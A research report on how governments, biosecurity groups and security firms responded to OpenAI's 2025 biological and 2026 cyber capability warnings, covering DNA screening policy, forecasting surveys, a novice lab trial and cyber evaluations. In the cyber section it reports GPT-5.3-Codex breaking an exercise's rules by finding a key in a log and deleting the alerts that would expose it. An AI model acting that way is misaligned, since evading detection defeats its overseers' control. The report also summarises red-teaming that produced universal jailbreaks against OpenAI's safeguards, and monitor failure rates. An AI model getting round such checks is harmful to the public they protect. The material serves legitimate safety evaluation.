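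AISI, the British institute, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited the institute with making the product safer. However, AISI had begun this work on o3 and an older set of safeguards, so the designation did not prompt it. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and got past some of its defences but not all. It found the product more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

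Security against theft is harder to judge. OpenAI described its controls in general terms, and the review *ChatGPT Agent* criticized the company for not saying whether it claimed to have met its own High standard. The reviewer considered that standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

### How much could defenders do in 29 days?

The lead time consists of the 12 days that remained in June after the forecast and the first 17 days of July:

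12 + 17 = 29 days

Defenders could not have planned around this figure, because OpenAI had named neither a model nor a date. The deep research system card of 25 February gave its readers 142 days' warning, but it was equally vague about timing.

A government cannot write a synthesis screening rule in 29 days. US agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for public comment alone, and officials have to draft the rule beforehand and revise it afterwards. A programme to detect new pathogens needs laboratories, staff and money, and a US agency with no spare funds would have had to wait at least until the next federal budget year began on 1 October, 76 days after the release.

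In practice, screening took far longer than that. In June 2026, almost a year after the forecast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for checks on sales of synthetic materials that could go into biological weapons (Fortune, 2026). Transformer had already complained in July 2025 that society was moving too slowly on such measures. The forecast also did not oblige any agency to act once a model crossed the threshold. In October 2026, Panjabi (2026) was still calling for "clear triggers for action" in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*.

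ChatGPT agent ran only on OpenAI's servers, so defenders had more time before open-weight models caught up. If that took three months, the earlier of Epoch AI's general estimates, they had about four months in all. That is still little time to pass a law or set up a national detection programme. A DNA supplier could have done more in that time, because it can change its own checks without waiting for a legislature.

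These calculations assume that the danger began with ChatGPT agent, but o3 was already in public use on the day of the forecast, and the two had similar results on most tests. If the agent was above the threshold, o3 may have been only just below it, in which case defenders had less warning of the ability itself than calculated.

### The July summit

OpenAI planned its biodefence summit for "a select group of government researchers and NGOs". They would discuss dual-use risks, compare progress and consider how OpenAI's models might speed up research, including work on medical countermeasures.

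The meeting took place. The main public account of it is a few lines in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* by Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Teran writes that government researchers and NGOs explored uses of OpenAI's models in biodefence and, to some extent, ways of reducing dual-use risks.

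She named no participants and reported no decisions, and OpenAI appears to have published no attendance list, agenda or outcome. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI's 2026 post announcing a later programme, reviews the company's earlier biosecurity work without mentioning the summit. The participants may have agreed on something in private, but the summit is weak evidence that defenders responded to the forecast, because OpenAI organised it and no public record connects it to a new budget, rule or change in practice.

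### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment

Teran thought other developers should follow OpenAI's example. She praised the company for acting without definitive evidence of danger, which she considered essential with new technologies. She also approved of the detailed system card, the external testing, the ongoing monitoring for misuse and the summit.

She praised the approach but left open whether the safeguards would work. She wanted to know how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could stop a determined attacker. The system card included some answers for the period before release, but only experience could show how the protections held up in public use.

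NTI's reaction is good evidence that an established biosecurity organisation had noticed the designation and understood it was precautionary. But Teran's advice was for AI developers. She did not ask DNA suppliers or health agencies to do anything differently, and she did not report that NTI had changed its own plans.

### Google and xAI

Google gave a similar warning two weeks after OpenAI's designation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach an "early alert threshold". Google sets this threshold below the level at which a model could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, so that it can detect when a model is getting close. Google needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the higher level, and added safeguards as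 a precaution.

Elon Musk's company xAI gave defenders no advance warning about Grok 4, because it published the model card about six weeks after the model's release. The model was already available on 10 July, when Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that it had no card. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, xAI called the model's expert-level biology its "area of highest concern". Grok 4 had scored between 60 and 71 percent on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three times the expert average. xAI still rated the overall risk of misuse as low, and said it had installed filters against biological and chemical weapons.

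The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared what the four companies had disclosed. It found reasonable outlines and decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, almost no information about Google's safeguards, and no explanation from xAI of what its filters were or how well they worked.

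## What biosecurity organisations and governments did, mid-2025 to March 2026

No government or biosecurity organisation appears to have changed a rule or a budget between mid-2025 and March 2026 because of what Anthropic or OpenAI had announced. The American government was meant to be rewriting its rules on synthesis screening, and biosecurity groups were telling it what to put in them, but President Trump had ordered the new rules before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Makers of screening software had closed a gap in their products, but they were responding to a research finding.

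### The executive order and its missed deadline

American officials first published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented this as a way to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology. The government's official position was therefore that AI makes screening more urgent, a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

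The framework had two stages, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to compare any sequence of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with lists of dangerous agents, and to check the customer if it matched. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for those known to make an organism toxic or harmful, even if they did not come from a listed agent. They would also have to detect short sequences that someone could join into a dangerous longer one.

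On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed his own order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order mainly targets "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious, and does not mention AI. Trump signed it 17 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 44 days before OpenAI's forecast. Nothing in the order suggests that the two companies' February 2025 warnings influenced it.

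The 90 days are a rough test of whether the warnings made anyone act faster. Anthropic's activation came on day 17, OpenAI's forecast on day 44 and ChatGPT agent on day 73. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that OSTP then missed the 3 August deadline for new guidance. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) was still asking the office whether a new framework existed.

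Suppliers had less certainty than before, because the order did not say which rules to follow until the new ones arrived. In October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned them that the move to screening by function was due on the 13th and that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* attributes the delay to a loss of interest in Washington, where biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until events in 2026 revived it. This explanation is a commentator's view, but it is consistent with the dates.

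The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

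The policy takes full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT agent. Even then it will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, and a beginner working alone, the kind of person both companies were worried about, would not have federal funding either. Some suppliers may screen all customers because they serve both federally and privately funded ones, but they are not required to.

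Developers' warnings may have contributed to the policy's concern about AI, but its penalties go back to the May 2025 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy takes account of the convergence of AI and biology, which the order did not mention. It does not credit any developer's designation for the change. In the order, Trump had already asked for "verifiable" screening, tied compliance to federal payments and threatened violators with up to five years without funding.

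### What biosecurity groups asked for

Groups that wanted stricter screening based their case on the executive order, even in the weeks around OpenAI's forecast. Quoting a warning from a leading AI company would have helped their case.

In June 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, recommended that from January 2026 federally funded scientists be required to buy from suppliers whose screening an independent assessor had tested (Mackelprang 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*). On 9 July, three weeks after the forecast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its own proposals, which began by praising Trump's "bold" order (Weathers 2025, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative had welcomed the order's screening provisions in the week Trump signed it,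 but had warned that other parts threatened useful research (*Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*).

The order was more useful to lobbyists because it named the office responsible and set a deadline for it to act, whereas OpenAI had only suggested stronger screening, without addressing anyone in particular. Even if the groups found the warnings alarming, they may have had no practical use for them.

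Later accounts of the campaign for screening are similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) traced the Senate bill of January 2026 to an earlier bill, a letter from ten members of Congress and the orders of both presidents. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. Some of the incidents Hopkins mentions are old, such as the 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that did not check the buyer properly.

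### The AI Action Plan, Britain and Europe

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The plan covers all of AI policy, with a short section on biosecurity. It would require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary assurances. The plan also proposes that suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, help evaluate leading models for national security risks.

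The plan matches the warnings more closely than any other official document of 2025. Unlike the May order, it gives AI as a reason for screening, and shared customer records would help against a beginner who splits an order among several suppliers. But the screening requirement repeats the one in the order, the Biden administration had already given AI as a reason for screening in 2024, and a national AI plan takes longer than six days to write. OpenAI's forecast came out five weeks before the plan and could have influenced the final draft, but the plan does not cite it.

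Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, too early for either company's 2025 warnings to have prompted it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, as part of a biotechnology law it had announced in 2024. Hopkins describes both measures as parallel to the American effort. She also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to keep access to American customers, in which case the 15-month delay in Washington also held back screening in other countries.

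### A fix to screening software, and an investment

DNA suppliers did make one concrete improvement, to the software they use to check orders. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to redesign proteins and found, in computer tests, that some of the redesigned sequences got past the software. They did not show that the designs would work as weapons. The software's makers released fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

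This changed practice, but it did not match the warnings well. OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about beginners using chatbots, while redesigning a protein to evade detection takes specialised tools and some skill. The *Science* study identified a particular failure in particular software, so the software's makers knew what to repair, whereas Anthropic had withheld the details of its own screening tests in May.

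In October 2025 Valthos, an American start-up that develops biodefence software, announced that it had raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI. The investment fits OpenAI's June forecast, which encouraged biosecurity start-ups, but as with its July summit, OpenAI was acting on its own warning. The funding would be better evidence of the forecast's influence if the other investors had said that the forecast persuaded them. No government or charitable foundation appears to have named either company's designation as the reason for a new grant in these months.

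| Action | After the warnings? | Stated reason | Fit with the threat to be expected from beginners | Cost or binding force | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, May 2025 | No | Dangerous pathogen research | Good on screening | Binds federal agencies | Yes |
| Advice on the new framework, June and July 2025 | Around the same time | The executive order | Good | Some staff time | Yes |
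| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | AI in general | Good | None until agencies act | Largely |
| Fixes to screening software, by October 2025 | Unclear | A research finding | Poor | Staff time | Unclear |
| Investment in Valthos, October 2025 | Yes | Biodefence | Fair | Part of $30 million | The investment was new |
| Replacement screening policy, November 2026 | Yes | The executive order, with AI taken into account | Good, but only for federally funded buyers | Loss of funding | Yes, since May 2025 |

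### What experts believed before and after

Expert opinion might show an effect that official documents do not, because people can take a warning seriously long before they change a rule. As a baseline, twelve biosecurity experts explain in *Anonymous answers*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, whether advances such as ChatGPT had changed their priorities. The interviews seem to date from late 2023 or the first half of 2024, since one expert refers to Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister and to the AI summit he hosted.

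The experts disagreed widely. One had shifted their work to AI. Another called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and dismissed fears about language models as science fiction, but thought that AI protein-design tools would soon defeat ordinary synthesis screening. A third admitted that they and many colleagues had mostly carried on with their existing work, and thought more people should switch to AI. Experts on both sides favoured synthesis screening, so campaigns for it in 2025 are weak evidence that the companies had changed anyone's mind.

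The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, published in January 2026, reports opinions from a meeting in Washington on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's activation and six days before OpenAI's forecast. More than 50 people from universities, industry and government attended. They broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, and several thought general-purpose chatbots could lower the barriers for malicious users. Others stressed how much still depended on tacit knowledge and experimental luck.

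The participants' main complaint was that evidence lagged because developers were releasing models faster than anyone could test them. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. Participants wanted a fast way for government to measure uplift, stronger synthesis screening and better detection of outbreaks. They also blamed slow progress on divided responsibility and a lack of champions. The report's summary and findings do not mention Anthropic's activation, although there were seven months after the meeting in which to add it.

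The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The resulting paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming that an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam about failed experiments.

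Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was already several times higher than they had thought.

They were more hopeful about safeguards. Asked to imagine that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. With safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent:

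(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.9

The safeguards would thus remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4 percent figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* assumes that developers protect their models against jailbreaks, that the most advanced models are not open-weight, and that major economies require suppliers to screen customers and orders. These defences were much stronger than those in place in March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had made progress on jailbreaks, but no American law required suppliers to screen, and developers were still releasing capable open-weight models.

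A second survey by the institute gives an idea of what experts thought after the designations. In August 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, told the institute about a laboratory trial it was running, and the institute asked 77 people to predict the results. The group also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3 percent (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

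This is odd, because the condition the earlier experts had attached to their 1.5 percent estimate had by then been met. If people believed such conditional forecasts, the estimate should have gone up. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys had different participants and defined the disaster slightly differently. But the second definition was broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. Neither o3's result nor the companies' warnings seem to have greatly changed how much danger the typical respondent saw.

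### The laboratory trial

In February 2026, Active Site published results from the larger trial of novices that Anthropic had been helping to fund. They were the best evidence so far on whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work.

The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience and lasted eight weeks. Active Site gave them all the materials they needed but very few instructions. It assigned them at random either to a control group with the internet but no language models, or to a group that could also use several models available in the summer of 2025. Some of those models had their biological safeguards removed. There were three core tasks:

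- growing human cells and keeping them alive over several generations;
- joining pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA;
- producing a virus by putting DNA into human cells.

Together these make up much of the work of reconstructing a virus from its genetic code, although the trial used adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease.

Five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include no benefit.

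With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If language models doubled a beginner's chance of finishing, about ten of the 77 people with access to them would have completed the tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, and that difference would still not be statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

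Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners may also struggle to get good answers from them. The same article cites a study by Scale AI, an American company, in which novices using language models scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. The latest models score 55 to 61 percent on their own.

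The results surprised most of the 77 forecasters. The group consisted of 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

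Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them the difference could be chance. In the earlier survey, experts had expected models to take at least five years longer than they did to match top virologists in a written exam. This time, experts overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Both mistakes make sense if exam scores are only weakly related to practical help, which would also make it hard to judge danger from the tests in a system card.

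Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues had also asked what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without them. The median forecaster's answer was 0.7 percent.

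### Does the trial undercut the designations?

The trial makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 had crossed either company's biological threshold. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and free materials, which a terrorist could not count on, and language models did not noticeably help them finish. Claude Opus 4 had improved beginners' written plans in Anthropic's trial, but better plans evidently did not lead to a comparable improvement in laboratory work.

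The companies may still have been right to take precautions. The trial's results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision and could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. The participants also had less experience than some of the people Anthropic had in mind, such as science graduates, and less than the graduate students whom the experts testing ChatGPT agent had expected to benefit most.

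Beginners in the trial still found the work very hard, so a health agency that read the 2025 designations as proof of an immediate threat would have overestimated the danger. One that read them as notice that the threat might come with the next model or two would have been about right. Officials who did nothing in 2025 were lucky that the work was still so hard, but they can't have been reacting to this evidence, because OSTP missed its deadline six months before anyone outside the trial could read the results.

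One objection is that Active Site tested novices with models that were out of date by the time it published. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one step that takes no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a method for joining them.

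Active Site had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to make the right plasmids. That suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the practical step was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count:

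12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 percent

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 percent

The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at laboratory work. It still suggests that bad advice held beginners back more than the original results implied, and a newer model can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and handled badly written questions better.

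This supports Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to prepare early, though it confirms that the models they were releasing in mid-2025 gave beginners poor advice on an essential step. The researchers tested what newer models say, which is easier to measure than what a beginner can do with it. Before this analysis appeared, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of people using 2026 models would complete the tasks in a repeat of the trial, rising to 11 percent by 2030.

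## OpenAI's High cyber forecast and the security field's first reaction, December 2025 to March 2026

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI forecast that its upcoming models might reach High capability in cybersecurity. Fifty-seven days later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that field. Security specialists noticed the forecast and mostly agreed with it, but by the end of March 2026 no outside company or government agency appears to have changed a budget, rule or working practice because of it.

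### The December forecast

OpenAI had already given a quieter warning in the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), published on 19 November for a model that writes and runs computer code. The company rated the model below High but expected later ones to cross the threshold "in the near future".

Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated the warning in a blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), this time with figures. GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on a set of hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High.

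In the post, OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. The High threshold in its Preparedness Framework instead concerns automation and scale. Zero-day attacks on well-defended systems sound closer to the framework's Critical level, while helping with a break-in is a lower bar than automating one. A security manager who read only the post could have expected a High model to be more or less capable than the formal threshold requires.

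To prepare for High capability, OpenAI planned to train its models to refuse clear requests for help with cybercrime and to monitor its products for suspicious activity, which it could block or redirect to a weaker model. It would also have outside specialists test the whole system by attacking it. The first new coding model came eight days later. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI called it stronger at cybersecurity than any model it had released, but still below High. OpenAI added safeguards anyway and withheld access through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model automatically.

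Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI had not said when the first High model would arrive or what type of model it would be. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told the outlet that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". If he was right, the organisations most at risk were those that did not monitor their networks, and they were probably also the least likely to read OpenAI's blog.

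### What a capture-the-flag score measures

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, which uses public challenges that require professional skills, such as taking a program apart to find its weaknesses. Each solution must combine at least two steps. The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools.

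The score measures how often the model solves a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in only one attempt in ten would still manage this about 72 percent of the time:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

This is a reasonable way to find out what a patient attacker could get from a model. But on a live network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The larger problem is that every challenge has a planned solution. Real attackers must choose a target, stay hidden, change their plan when something goes wrong and sometimes trick an employee. OpenAI acknowledged that its challenges test none of this. A high score is good evidence that a model can carry out individual steps of an attack, but weak evidence that it can complete a whole attack.

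The increase from 27 to 76 percent in three months was still hard to dismiss. Part of it may have come from the model's persistence. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work coherently over millions of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, which fits Matin's explanation.

### What OpenAI offered defenders

OpenAI's framework requires it to help improve cyberdefence policies and tools when a model reaches High, according to the text The Decoder reproduced. In December the company's main offers were a code-scanning agent, trusted access and an advisory council.

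SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the agent's launch to 30 October, 41 days before the forecast. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent reads a project's entire code and works out what an attacker might want from it. It then checks each new change for flaws, tries to trigger them in an isolated environment, and proposes fixes for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects.

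Few defenders could use Aardvark at first. OpenAI said in its *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* that it was choosing a small group of participants. Applicants had to keep their code on GitHub's cloud service and promise to give feedback.

OpenAI promised trusted access "soon" in its December post. Eight days later, it invited applications to a pilot for security professionals with a record of reporting flaws responsibly and for organisations with a clear professional need. It opened a broader programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added further tiers in April.

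| Offer | When it opened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | 30 October 2025 | A small group of selected partners |
| First trusted access pilot | Applications from 18 December 2025 | Vetted professionals and organisations, by invitation |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | 5 February 2026 | People who verified their identity; more permissive models by invitation only |
| $10 million in API credits | 5 February 2026 | Teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
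| Codex Security, the renamed Aardvark | 6 March 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise, Business and Edu customers, free for a month |
| Frontier Risk Council | No opening announced by the end of March | Experienced defenders, who would advise OpenAI |

On the day of the forecast, then, a hospital's security team could apply for Aardvark but had to wait for the rest. OpenAI said it would soon share more about the Frontier Risk Council, which was to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, but it does not appear to have named any members by the end of March. OpenAI first named organisations in the trusted access programme in April, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*.

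### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

Altman announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. In the system card, however, OpenAI described the designation as precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

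OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating the attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company chose three tests associated with these skills and set a pass mark for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for High but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target.

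| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex, rated below High | GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench: finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: completing attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular's network attack tasks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
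| Irregular's tasks in avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

The only test result in the December post was a capture-the-flag score, and that test did not distinguish the first High model from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Their CVE-Bench scores were also close. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so a gap of three percentage points amounts to about three of the 102 attempts. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. If GPT-5.2-Codex failed that test, a handful more successful attempts might have put it at High. OpenAI did not publish the pass marks, so outsiders cannot check whether it failed.

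The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, where the model has to plan an attack that combines several weaknesses. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used the results to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied the necessary memory addresses. But a scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks have less clutter than real ones and no active defenders.

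The model failed a scenario that required it to avoid detection, although it first got through by breaking the rules of the exercise. After setting off too many alerts, it searched the system, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and captured the flag. A real intruder might well have done the same. OpenAI closed the loophole, and the model could not complete the scenario again.

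Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Model Evaluation*. The new model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios, because it lost track of its plan or failed to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. The comparison with the older models is imperfect because Irregular ran them with different supporting software.

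There was also evidence on the other side from CAISI, the American testing centre. Its specialists used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, rather than in exercises with a planned solution, and the model was still making progress after tens of hours. However, experts were directing the work, and finding a bug is only part of an attack. Together, the results support the wording "cannot rule out" much better than Altman's "hits".

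### Restrictions at release

Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex from the first day, but OpenAI delayed full API access to make automated misuse harder. Anyone who often used the model's riskier abilities had to verify their identity through trusted access. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that automated monitors would redirect high-risk requests to GPT-5.2.

The monitors could inconvenience defenders, who often ask the same questions as attackers. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the main monitor caught 89 percent of the risky answers, but only 24 percent of the answers it flagged were risky. The rate of false alarms in ordinary use may be quite different. Still, professionals who test clients' networks had good reason to apply for trusted access.

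The safeguards were also not hard for skilled testers to break. Red-teamers testing the monitor on earlier Codex models spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, or one every 229 hours. AISI developed a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on roughly 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests.

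OpenAI also narrowed one of its requirements. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against a misaligned model before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust test for that ability. OpenAI may well have intended this limit all along, but outsiders learned of it only when the company first had to apply the rule.

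### How much notice defenders had

The lead time consists of the 21 days that remained in December, all of January and the first five days of February:

21 + 31 + 5 = 57 days

Defenders had 78 days' warning, counting from the November system card. In January, Altman said Codex would reach High the following week, which narrowed down the date but left almost no time to prepare.

Fifty-seven days is short notice for software maintenance, although it is nearly twice what OpenAI had given in biology, and a security team can act faster than a legislature. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and only one of those days, 13 January, fell within the period. A company that wanted to hire staff or replace old equipment would have needed much longer.

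As in biology, part of the danger may have arrived before the designation. If Irregular was right that GPT-5.2-Codex was about as capable as the designated model, defenders had only eight days between the December forecast and its release. They had more time before anyone could download a similar model. AISI later estimated that open-weight models would take four to seven months to catch up, which gives a date between early June and early September 2026, roughly six to nine months after the forecast.

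### How the security field reacted

The trade press covered the forecast widely but treated it as confirming what readers already knew. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) wrote that it "should come as a surprise to exactly no one". Michael Bell, head of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the danger was technically realistic and expected criminals to exploit it on a large scale. John Carberry of Xcape, another security company, was relieved that OpenAI planned several ordinary layers of protection instead of relying on "magical filters". Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, advised defenders to prepare their existing protections for AI and limit what AI agents could do on their networks.

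These comments show that some professionals had read the forecast and taken it seriously. But all three offered advice, and none reported changing anything in their own organisation. Their companies also sell security products or services, so they had a reason to agree that the threat was growing.

People outside the security industry also noticed the forecast. Carrier Management (2025), a magazine for insurance executives, reported it the next day. Insurers could have required better security from customers who wanted cyber cover, but none appears to have announced such a change because of the forecast. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the warning in its database of AI incidents. Its entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), classed the warning as a "hazard" because no harm had yet occurred.

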